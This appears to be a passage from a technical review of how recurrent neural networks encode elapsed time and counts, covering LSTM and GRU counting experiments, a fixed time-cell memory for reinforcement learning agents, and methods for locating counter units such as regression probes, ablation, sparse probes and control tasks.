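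The LSTM's late failure comes from small errors in its gates. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 on each a and falls by 0.98 on each b. After 100 of each, the counter is at 1 instead of 0, as if one b were still missing. These errors matter when a count up has to match a count down. A constant step of 0.99 would not harm a measure of elapsed time alone, since a probe can rescale it.

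Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, used networks small enough to plot the whole state. They trained the networks on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ from 1 to 10, and then tested longer strings until the networks failed. In their most successful LSTM, which had two units, each a moved the cell state by about 0.4 in the same direction. The first b shifted the state sideways, and the b's then moved it back in steps of the same size. When it was near its starting height, the network predicted the end of the string. The best GRU followed a similar path, but its steps became shorter with every a. Both networks handled the plotted string, which had $n = 14$, so the GRU's steps were still large enough to keep count at that length.

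Fun and colleagues' totals favor the LSTM less clearly than their plots do. Standard LSTMs with two units reached $n = 19$ on average and 32 at best. GRUs averaged about 5 with two units and about 11 with three, but the best GRU reached 40. The best results came from LSTMs with peephole connections from the cell state to the gates. Two of 20 such networks were still correct beyond $n = 100{,}000$, where testing stopped. Fun and colleagues also gave the GRU separate gates for keeping and adding, so that adding no longer required erasing, but it performed no better. An additive update therefore makes an exact counter possible, but does not ensure that training will produce one.

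In strings of the form $a^nb^n$, the count rises and then falls once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, used balanced brackets, where the count can rise and fall many times. They trained networks with three units on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100, counting a string as correct only if the network predicted the possible next symbols at every position. The median score over ten runs was 100% for LSTMs, 84.38% for GRUs and 7.19% for tanh networks. An LSTM with a single unit was enough. The tanh networks had a median of only 41.89% even on new strings of the trained lengths, which suggests that they had trouble learning the task as well as extending it to longer strings.

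Merrill's experiment went against his classification. He trained networks with two units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form $a^nb^nc$, with $n$ from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with $n$ from 2,000 to 2,200. Tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs all scored at least 99.9%. Merrill suspects that earlier attempts with GRUs failed because they trained the networks to accept or reject strings, which gives one signal at the end, whereas predicting each symbol gives feedback throughout the string.

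He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at each step. The LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the tanh network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. All three still predicted every c correctly, so the two failing networks may have predicted c after every b, which would get about half of the symbols right. An LSTM can count in steps of 1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise, but a single unit confined to the range from −1 to 1 needs steps of about 0.002 to represent 1,000 counts. This puts a bounded code at a disadvantage when the state is noisy, but it does not prevent a bounded network without noise from counting into the thousands.

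*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that single-layer tanh networks and LSTMs generalised almost perfectly to longer sequences on a range of counting tasks, while the newer recurrent models S4, Mamba and RWKV did worse overall. These scores come from the best checkpoint of the best of five runs, so they measure what a design can achieve rather than what it usually learns. The paper tentatively attributes the gap to the newer models' linear state updates. Linearity alone cannot prevent a network from counting steps, since the update $c_t = c_{t-1} + v$ is linear. One of the tasks was counting modulo 10, which needs only ten states because the count restarts after every tenth item, so a bounded network can in principle continue it forever.

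### An agent with a built-in memory for time

Designers can also supply the time code instead of leaving it to training. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, built an agent whose recurrent weights are calculated in advance and never trained. Its memory first passes each input feature $f_t$ to a bank of units with fixed decay rates $s$:

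$$F_{s;t} = e^{-s} F_{s;t-1} + f_t .$$

After a single pulse, each unit holds the decaying trace $e^{-st}$. A second layer with fixed weights combines neighbouring traces into time cells. The principle is that the difference between a slow trace and a fast one starts at zero, rises as the fast one fades, and falls as the slow one follows. In the continuous version of the model, a cell with peak time $\tau$ responds in proportion to

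$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(u e^{-u}\right)^k, \qquad u = \frac{t}{\tau},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets how sharp the peak is. The ratio of the response's standard deviation to its mean is $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ for every cell, so a cell that peaks ten times as late is ten times as wide. Kabir and colleagues used eight peak times, spaced logarithmically from 1 to 1,000 steps.

With logarithmic spacing, slowing everything down by a factor $a$ moves the pattern of activity along the row of cells without changing its shape, because $\log(at) = \log a + \log t$. A task with intervals of 300 steps should therefore be about as hard to learn as one with intervals of 30.

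To test this, Kabir and colleagues gave agents a timing task modelled on an experiment with rats. Each trial contained one of six intervals, and the agent had to turn one way after the three shorter ones and the other way after the three longer ones. The intervals ran from 30 to 48 steps in the fastest version and from 300 to 480 in the slowest. The agents with the built-in memory learned at about the same speed at every scale, both with a simple one-number input and with camera images of a simulated maze. LSTM agents learned the simple version at speeds that depended on the scale, and did not learn the version with images. Results were similar on tasks that required comparing two intervals or matching a stimulus to an earlier one. In a task that required reproducing an interval, the LSTM agents learned quickly only for short intervals, though Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that much longer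 training might have helped.

In a further test, they trained the agent at one time scale and then slowed the whole environment by a factor of 2 or 4. They added a convolution, which looks for the same pattern at every position along the row of cells, and a pooling step, which keeps only the strongest match. The agent performed perfectly at both new scales without further training, but a simple recurrent network did not. Pooling makes the agent insensitive to time scale by discarding the pattern's position along the row, so absolute time should be much harder to recover after pooling than before.

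The agent learned less well without the layer of time cells, when it received only the decaying traces. The cells are weighted sums of the traces, so they contain no information that the traces lack. A time code can therefore be linearly readable and still be hard for the rest of the agent to learn from. Performance with the built-in code also depended on its settings, dropping when the range of peak times did not suit the task. Cells near the upper end of the range departed from the ideal shape, but extending the range takes few extra cells because their number grows only with the logarithm of the range.

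*Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) extends this work to deep networks with SITHCon, a convolutional network in which every layer has its own row of logarithmically spaced time cells for each feature. A convolution and a pooling step pick out patterns over time, and the next layer stores these patterns in its own time cells. As in the reinforcement learning agent, a change in the speed of the input shifts the pattern along the row.

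## Methods for finding counter units

When a network learns its time code in training instead of having it designed in, researchers have to find which units carry it. They often look for counter units, which are single units whose value rises or falls by a nearly constant amount at each step or at each event of some kind. A plot of the activations can suggest that a unit is a counter, but showing that the network depends on it requires a test such as removing the unit.

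### Plotting activations

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one cell-state unit. One unit's value started high on each line and declined slowly with every character until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Other units were active inside quotation marks or rose with the indentation of the code.

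The line-length unit starts again on every line, so it measures time since an event. It should have almost no correlation with position in the whole text, and a search based on the step count would miss it. The plot also does not show whether the unit holds a running total or a decaying trace, and the two are harder to tell apart because the colours show the tanh of the cell value.

Karpathy and colleagues also recorded how often each gate was above 0.9. Some forget gates were almost always above it, and they describe the units with those gates as nearly perfect integrators. But 0.9 is a low threshold for counting. With a forget gate held at 0.9, a running total levels off at ten times the amount added per step, so gate statistics can narrow the search for counter units but can't confirm that a unit counts.

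Small networks are easier to inspect because researchers can plot every unit. Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs with eight units on strings that mix six kinds of brackets, where each kind has to balance but different kinds may cross, as in "([)]". They plotted the cell state of one network next to the number of open brackets of each kind, and six of the eight units followed the six counts closely. They sometimes also found units that counted the length of the input, which the task doesn't require, since the legal next symbols depend only on which brackets are open.

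In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) began with a network small enough to explain almost completely. An encoder LSTM read a string of a's and b's, and a decoder LSTM, starting from the encoder's final state, had to reproduce the string. Each LSTM had four units. The training set contained 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters.

In the trained network, the cell value of unit 1 fell by about 1 for every letter the encoder read, so after seven letters it might be −6.99. It then rose by about 1 for every letter the decoder wrote, and when it reached zero, the probability of the end-of-string token rose sharply. During decoding, the unit's value was therefore roughly minus the number of letters still to be written.

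The other units held the content of the string. Unit 2 recorded the number of b's minus the number of a's, and unit 3 recorded the number of a's at the start. Unit 4's role was less clear, and its value was partly correlated with length.

The counter explains the errors the network made on longer strings. For strings up to length 14, the network sometimes confused an a with a b, but its output was always the right length. Given 28 b's, it wrote 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the counter's steps not being exactly 1.0, which lets small differences between counting down and counting up accumulate.

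### Ranking single units

When a layer has too many units to plot, researchers fit a separate regression for each unit, using only that unit to predict the step count. They then rank the units by R².

Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, used this ranking on a memory task. The network reads a sequence of words and then must name the middle one. All sequences have the same length, so a network can solve the task by counting to the middle and storing the word there until the end. An LSTM with 100 units trained on English text solved the task perfectly on sequences of 300 words, even when the test sequences were random strings of rare words. LSTMs trained on uniformly random words failed beyond length 10, even with 800 units, so learning to count this far depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

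A linear regression on the whole cell state of the 100-unit network predicted the number of words read with an R² of 0.998 on the test set. The best single units, unit 77 and unit 61, had R² values of 0.919 and 0.901. On a sample input, both rose in a straight line up to the target word and then fell to nearly zero.

These scores depend on which steps are included in the regression. A unit that rises linearly from 0 until the middle of the sequence, then drops back to 0 and stays there, has an R² of 0.2 over the whole sequence. If the sample input is typical, the scores of 0.919 and 0.901 must come mainly from the steps up to the target. A ranking over all 300 steps could place such a unit low, even though it counts almost perfectly while the network needs a count. Because the target is always in the same place, the data can't show whether the unit counts the words so far or the words left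 before the target.

Shi and colleagues applied the same approach to a full translation system, trained on about 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. Its encoder has two LSTM layers of 1,000 units each. The researchers recorded the cell state after each of 143,379 words and used regression to predict the number of words so far from it. The R² was 0.990 using all the units in the first layer and 0.981 using all those in the second. No single unit tracked the count nearly as well as the counter in the copying network, and the best one in the second layer, unit 109, had an R² of 0.894.

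### Searching for small sets

If no single unit predicts the step count well enough, the next step is to look for a few units that predict it well together. Shi and colleagues chose ten units per layer in three ways: by taking the ten with the highest individual R², by greedy search, and by beam search. The greedy search starts with the best unit and repeatedly adds whichever unit raises the joint R² most. The beam search works the same way but keeps several candidate sets at each stage.

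| Units in the regression | R², first layer | R², second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the highest individual R² | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Ten from greedy search | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| Ten from beam search | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| All 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |

In the first layer, the ten units with the highest individual R² do much worse together than the ten chosen by greedy search. Shi and colleagues do not discuss why, but the individually best units must largely carry the same information. Greedy search always picks the unit with the highest individual R² first, so both sets contain that unit. The other nine units in the greedy set have individual scores no higher than the other nine in the individual ranking, yet they add more.

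A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the step count $t$ has been rescaled to a variance of 1, and unit A holds $t + e$, where $e$ is an error with variance 0.25 that is unrelated to $t$. Its R² is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.8 .$$

A second unit that holds $t + e$, like A, has the same high R² but adds nothing, because averaging the two units doesn't reduce the error $e$. A unit with a larger error, of variance 1, has an R² of 0.5 alone, but if its error is independent of $e$, adding it to A raises the joint R² to 0.83. The best partner for A is a unit that holds only $e$. A ranking by individual R² would put this unit last, with a score of 0, but subtracting it from A gives $t$ exactly and an R² of 1.

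The greedy search finds such partners because it scores each candidate together with the units already chosen. Choosing ten of 1,000 units takes 9,955 regressions, while trying every possible set of ten would take about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$. But the greedy search never removes a unit, and the best set of a given size may not contain the best smaller set. In the second layer, for example, the beam search's best set of seven dropped unit 928 from its best set of six and added two others. Still, the beam search scored only 0.001 higher than the greedy search in each layer.

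Most of the gain comes from the first few units. In the second layer, units 109 and 334 reach 0.936 together, and a set of four reaches 0.947, the same as the ten units that score best individually. Shi and colleagues plotted units 109 and 334 while the system translated one sentence, and the two moved similarly but not identically. The probability of ending the sentence jumped from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ and then to 0.998 within a few steps, so neither unit acts as a simple switch, unlike unit 1 in the copying network. They interpret this to mean that both units contribute to the decision to stop, but their evidence is a plot of one sentence, and they did not alter the units to test the interpretation.

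### Sparse probes

A greedy or beam search is one way to fit a probe with at most $k$ nonzero weights. A sparse penalty selects units during the fit itself. The elastic net combines the ridge penalty, here written $\lambda_2 \lVert w \rVert^2$, with an L1 penalty, $\lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i|$, which can set weights to exactly zero. Take a single unit whose correlation with the step count is $r > 0$, rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and average the squared error over the samples. With only the L1 penalty, the probe minimises

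$$1 - 2wr + w^2 + \lambda_1 |w| ,$$

and the best weight is $r - \lambda_1/2$, or zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda_1/2$. With only the ridge penalty, the best weight is $r/(1 + \lambda_2)$, which is small for a weak unit but never zero.

The penalties also differ in how they divide weight between copies. If two identical units share a total weight of 1, the ridge penalty is lowest when each gets 0.5, while the L1 penalty is the same for any split in which neither weight is negative. With near copies, a small advantage on the fitting data can lead an L1 probe to give one unit all the weight and drop the other from the list. A unit missing from a sparse probe may therefore contain the same information as one that is present.

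Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used an elastic net classifier because its ridge term tends to keep groups of correlated units together. They ranked the units of LSTM translation and language models by the size of their classifier weights. One classifier predicted whether a word was at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. The top unit's activation was strongly negative at the beginning, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Their translation encoder reads each sentence in both directions, so its units can reflect the distance to the end as well as the distance from the start. A forward-only encoder could not identify the middle, because it has not yet read the rest of the sentence.

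They then checked how much information the ranking leaves out, using part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) rather than position. With all units of an English translation encoder, the classifier was 93.5% accurate. When they kept only the top-ranked tenth of the units and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%. When they kept only the bottom tenth, it fell to 15.8%. Fitting a new classifier to each group gave 89.1% for the top tenth and 80.6% for the bottom tenth, so the lowest-ranked units also held most of the information, but the original classifier gave them little weight. Some properties are also concentrated in fewer units than others. Dalvi and colleagues found the names of months in a couple of units and nouns spread over several dozen, and *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar difference in transformers between interjections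 and verbs.

The probe used to score a ranking can also make it look better or worse than it is. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 units in several layers of a transformer for grammatical attributes such as tense. They tested the top $k$ units with two kinds of probe, one linear and one that models the units' values as Gaussian, and repeated the test with random and reversed rankings. In almost half of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the original rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking.

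For small sets, the linear probe was more accurate with units that a greedy search had chosen for the Gaussian probe than with the units it weighted most heavily itself. This fits the pattern in the translation encoder, where units chosen as a set did better than units chosen one by one. For larger sets, the linear probe's own ranking was better. Antverg and Belinkov tested categories in transformers rather than time in recurrent networks, but a search for counter units can easily use the same control, and should report how well the same probe does with $k$ random units. Shi and colleagues don't report this, and ten random units might do quite well in a layer where all 1,000 reach 0.990.

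### Matching units across networks

For all of these probes, the researcher must name the quantity in advance. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that important units should appear in several separately trained networks. They trained 18 LSTM networks with 500 units per layer, three to translate English into each of five languages and three to reproduce the English sentence. The three networks for each target language were trained on different sentences. They then ran all the networks on the same text and correlated the activations of units in different networks.

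For unit $i$ of network $m$, written $x_i^m$, two of their scores are

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr} = \max_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j\, |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|, \qquad \mathrm{MinCorr} = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j\, |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})| ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation coefficient. A unit has a high MaxCorr if it has a close match in at least one other network, and a high MinCorr only if it has a good match in every other network. A third score measures how well a linear regression on all the units of another network predicts the unit.

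The method found position units without using any position labels. In one English–Spanish network, units 464 and 342 ranked first and second under both MaxCorr and MinCorr, and a word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% and 88% of the variance in their respective values. Position accounted for at least 63% of the variance in eight of the top ten units under MinCorr, but in only three of the top ten under MaxCorr and three under the regression score. The regression score tended to rank units higher if they depended on which word the network was reading. Bau and colleagues suggest that information about the word is spread over many units, while position is simple enough for a few units to represent.

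The 92% from Bau and colleagues is the share of the unit's variance that position explains, whether or not the relationship is linear. A linear probe's R² is the share of the variance in position that a linear function of the unit explains. The two can differ greatly. If a unit is active only at step 5 of every ten-step sequence, position explains 100% of its variance, but a linear probe on that unit predicts the step with an R² of only 0.003. A high value on the first measure can therefore come from a counter or a time cell, and distinguishing them requires a plot or a regression.

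Dalvi and colleagues also ranked units by their best match in another network, and the top position units were the same ones their sparse classifier had found. This agreement makes it unlikely that the units are an artefact of one probe, but it does not show that training created them. The separately trained networks share an architecture and read the same sentences, so they might have had matching position units before training. Running the same comparison on untrained networks would test this.

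### Removing units

Bau and colleagues tested whether highly ranked units affect translation by setting them to zero after the encoder had read the sentence, then having the decoder translate from the remaining units. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Removing the top 50 of 500 units lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. The top 50 include units for position, particular words and grammar, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss is due to position.

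Removing units one at a time gives a more specific result. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, did this for grammatical number instead of time. Their network had two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb must agree with "boys" and not with the nearer noun, "car".

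Of the 1,300 units, only two consistently reduced the network's accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance when removed. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on the reverse case fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each unit mattered for only one kind of subject, so a test set that mixed the two kinds could have hidden much of the effect.

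On the easiest sentences, where the verb follows the subject directly or after one or two adverbs, removing any one unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear probe to all the units except the two number units, and it could still decode the subject's number for several words. At the next noun, the probe began to give that noun's number instead. A search by probe score on easy sentences would therefore find many units that hold the subject's number, while removing units on hard sentences isolates the two that keep it until the verb. Elapsed time could have similar backups, so a unit may still contribute to the count even if removing it has no effect.

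They also searched for units that track syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. Depth tends to grow with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that merely counts words would look like a depth unit. To avoid this, they sampled words so that every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8 was equally common. The same sampling could help keep a search for counter units from returning units that track depth.

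Zero is an awkward replacement value for a counter unit. In the copying network of Shi and colleagues, a value of zero in unit 1 means that the string is finished. Setting the unit to zero during decoding would therefore change the count rather than delete it, and the network should end its output at once. Shifting the unit by 2 would be more informative, because the output should then be two letters too long or too short. The paper does not report either test.

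### Testing the search on hand-built networks

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units are counters, so it is hard to tell whether a search has missed one or reported a false one. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built LSTMs with hand-set weights and used them to test methods that score how much each input symbol contributed to a decision. All five methods failed on at least some of the networks. The same networks could also be used to test searches for counter units, because the role of every unit is known.

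The simplest network for testing a search for elapsed time decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. It has a single unit, with its gates held close to 1, and the candidate is $+v$ for an a and $-v$ for a b, where $v = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$. The unit therefore counts the difference between the number of a's and the number of b's. On random strings that contain equal numbers of a's and b's on average, this difference is uncorrelated with the step count, so the search should reject the unit. Changing one weight so that both letters add $v$ would make the unit count steps, and the search should then find it.

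A larger network looks for certain pairs of letters in strings of a, b, c and d, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. It has seven counters. Four count the occurrences of each letter, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. After "aaabbc", the cell state is

$$c = v\,(3,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0) .$$

No unit in this network counts steps. But every letter adds $v$ to exactly one of the first four counters, so their sum divided by $v$ is the step count, and a linear probe reads it with an R² of 1. Suppose the strings are random, 100 letters long, and contain the four letters equally often on average. The count of any one letter is then close to a quarter of the steps so far, with some random variation. At step $t$ it has mean $t/4$ and variance $3t/16$, so its R² as a predictor of $t$ is

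$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + 3\,\bar t} = \frac{833}{833 + 151.5} \approx 0.85 .$$

That is not far below the 0.894 of unit 109 in the translation encoder, so a unit with a score at this level may be counting one common type of event rather than steps. Distinguishing the two requires both the joint score and a check of what changes each unit's activation. The counts of two letters together reach 0.94, those of three letters 0.98, and those of all four exactly 1.

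The network also contains near copies of some counters. After the first a in a string, each b raises both the counter for b's and the counter for b's that follow an a. The counters for b and c together with their near copies would score only about 0.94, about the same as the counters for b and c alone, while the counters for the four letters score 1. A search method that handles redundancy well should find those four counters.

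Hao built a second network for the same task that has no counters. It simulates a finite-state machine, and its forget gates clear the cell state at every step. The two networks classify every string identically, so no one can tell from their outputs which one counts. A good search method should find counters in the first network and none in the second.

Researchers can also make hand-built counters imperfect by a known amount. In the network that compares a's and b's, Hao lowered the gates from practically 1 to 0.982, and accuracy on 1,000 test strings fell to 90.1%. With such gates, a unit that gains $v$ at every step levels off at about $55v$, so researchers could test how much leakage it takes for a search method to miss the unit. However, all these networks keep each count in its own unit, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained network that spreads one count over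 many units.

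## Time spread over many units: what a linear probe shows and misses

A search for counter units can find none in a network whose whole state predicts the step count almost perfectly. One way to describe how the count is spread is to compare the R² of the best single unit with the R² of a linear probe on all the units. The code is localised if the two are close and distributed if the probe's R² is much higher. In the word-memory network of Liu and colleagues, the best unit had an R² of 0.919 and the whole cell state 0.998, so the count there is mostly localised.

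These labels depend on the axes. If a researcher rotates the state so that each new coordinate mixes the old ones, a linear probe without a penalty scores exactly the same, but the single-unit scores can change completely. The original axes are special in gated networks because the gates and the tanh act on each coordinate separately, but training doesn't necessarily align time with one of them.

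### One time cell per step

In the simplest sequence of $T$ time cells, unit $i$ is 1 on step $i$ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on these units predicts elapsed time with an R² of 1.0 over the $T$ steps, however large $T$ is.

For a single unit, write $m = (T+1)/2$ for the mean step. The step numbers have variance $(T^2-1)/12$, and the unit has mean $1/T$ and variance $(T-1)/T^2$. The product of the step number and the unit's activity is $i$ on one step and 0 on all the others, so their covariance is $(i-m)/T$. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

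$$R_i^2 = \frac{12\,(i-m)^2}{(T-1)(T^2-1)} .$$

Over 5 steps, the units score 0.5, 0.125, 0, 0.125 and 0.5. The first and last units always score highest, and their score simplifies to $3/(T+1)$, which is 0.03 over 100 steps.

The middle unit of the five scores 0 even though it marks step 3 perfectly, so units can all score low and still carry a lot of information about time.

Small sets of these cells also fit poorly. The best ten of 100 together reach an R² of 0.27, and it takes 54 cells to pass 0.90. Two units in the translation encoder reached 0.936, so its count is very unlikely to be made up of cells like these.

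R² can also stay high when cells are missing. If a researcher removes ten neighbouring cells out of 100, nothing in the state distinguishes the ten steps those cells marked. A refitted probe predicts the average of the ten steps, so it is never off by more than 4.5 steps and its R² is still 0.999. A classifier with one bin per step would show the loss more clearly, since its accuracy would fall from 100% to 91%.

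### A faint signal in every unit

Now let $\tau$ be the step count rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let each of 100 units hold

$$x_i = a\tau + e_i ,$$

where the noise $e_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from unit to unit. Adding up the units and dividing by 10 gives the state's position along the time direction:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i = 10a\tau + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{100} e_i .$$

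Time contributes a variance of $100a^2$ to this sum, and the noise contributes $\sigma^2$, the same as in one unit. If time's share is nine times as large as the noise's, then $a^2 = 0.09\,\sigma^2$, and the scores are

$$R^2_{\text{all}} = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.90, \qquad R^2_{\text{one}} = \frac{0.09}{1 + 0.09} \approx 0.08 .$$

This code is highly redundant. A probe on any $k$ units scores $0.09k/(1+0.09k)$, so it scores 0.89 with ten units removed and still 0.82 with half removed. Removing a few units may therefore change neither the probe's score nor the network's behaviour, even if the network relies on elapsed time. Searching for the ten best units would not help either, since any ten score 0.47.

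The high joint score depends on the noise being independent across units. If a tenth of each unit's noise variance comes from a source that all the units share, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.45, because averaging does not remove shared noise.

A good joint score also doesn't show that anything in the state counts time. In *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, Huang, Shamsnia and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the visual and parietal cortex of mice that passively received a repeated brief sound and image. Some neurons responded to the stimulus and then quieted down. Others fell silent and then recovered, so their activity rose until the next stimulus in a way that resembled anticipation. Because the neurons quieted or recovered at different speeds, their combined activity gave a good reading of the time since the last stimulus.

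Huang and colleagues conclude that the neurons were relaxing after the stimulus, so the rise was probably not anticipation. It was already present in mice that were new to the stimuli and received them at random intervals of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. When the interval switched between 1 and 2 seconds, the responses changed immediately rather than gradually. Decaying traces in a recurrent network could produce an equally good probe score without any unit that ramps at a constant rate.

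### Probe weights and information

In the third example, unit 1 holds $t + n$ and unit 2 holds only $n$, where $n$ is noise unrelated to time. The probe recovers $t$ with weights of 1 and −1, although unit 2 carries no information about time. Rescaling the units, as researchers usually do before fitting, doesn't help much. If $t$ and $n$ both have variance 1, the weights become 1.41 and −1, and anyone who treated their sizes as each unit's share of the time code would attribute about 40% of it to unit 2.

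Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings with linear models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) point out that the right method depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, and decoder weights can be misleading about that.

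Their remedy, now known as the Haufe transformation, replaces each unit's weight with the covariance between the unit and the probe's prediction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, which predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions, explains it with almost the same pair of features. For units 1 and 2, with $v$ for the variance of the noise and a variance of 1 for $t$, the calculation is

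$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Unit 2 now gets zero, as it should.

The transformed weights can miss units that encode time. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every unit on the fitting data, so a unit's covariance with the predicted time equals its covariance with the true time. When the units have equal variances, the transformed weights therefore rank them in the same order as their individual R² values. The middle time cell gets zero again, although it marks its step perfectly. Since raw weights can highlight units that carry no information about time, neither set of weights is enough to locate the code.

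### Time as an angle

Two units that trace one full turn of a circle fix the time exactly, but a linear regression on them scores only 0.61. To derive this score, let time run from 0 to 1, so that the units hold $\cos 2\pi t$ and $\sin 2\pi t$. The cosine is symmetric about the middle of the interval, so its covariance with $t$ is zero. The sine has variance 1/2 and covariance $-1/2\pi$ with $t$, which itself has variance 1/12. Hence

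$$R^2 = \frac{(1/2\pi)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{12}} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61 .$$

The score depends heavily on how much of the circle the state covers. The same two units would score 0.99 over half a turn and 0.15 over two turns. Over two turns, though, each angle corresponds to two different times, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, could score above 0.25.

The four examples compare as follows, with 100 steps for the time cells and equal variances for $t$ and $n$ in the third row:

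| Code | Best single unit, R² | Linear probe on all units, R² |
|---|---|---|
| One time cell per step | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Faint signal in 100 units | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| $t + n$ and $n$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One full turn | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the last row, exact time requires both units, because the sine takes most of its values twice per turn. The row would still count as localised by the definition above, because the best unit scores as high as the whole state. Comparing the scores describes only the part of the code that a linear regression can read.

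A low score therefore isn't evidence that the state lacks information about elapsed time. When researchers suspect a circular code, they can keep the linear probe and change its target. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* decodes the angles of visual stimuli from electrical recordings of the brain by fitting one linear regression to the sine of the angle and another to the cosine, then computing the angle from the two predictions. The same approach would recover time perfectly in the last example, but it requires guessing the period. A researcher who tries many periods should choose among them using episodes that aren't part of the final score.

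### Nonlinear probes and control tasks

A more general approach is a nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). This is a small neural network that computes several weighted sums of the state, typically sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results. With enough of these sums, it could learn to compute the time from the angle.

The standard objection is that such a probe may learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, if a state stored every observation separately, a flexible probe could learn to count them even if nothing in the network had done so.

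Their reply is to test the probe on a control task with random answers. They used vectors from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions, to predict the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

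| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe and much better at memorising. Making its hidden layer smaller restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes by randomly zeroing some of their values, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

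A control task for elapsed time needs some care. The simplest version shuffles the targets. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times for its regression probes and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}} .$$

With squared errors on held-out episodes, the formula comparing the probe with a shuffled control gives roughly the ordinary R². No probe can learn anything from fully shuffled step numbers, so the control error is close to the variance of the steps.

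A closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign each step number a random value and keep the assignment the same in every episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Because early states succeed more often than late ones, a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore gives all states at a position the same random label and subtracts the control probe's score from the real probe's. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had used more than position.

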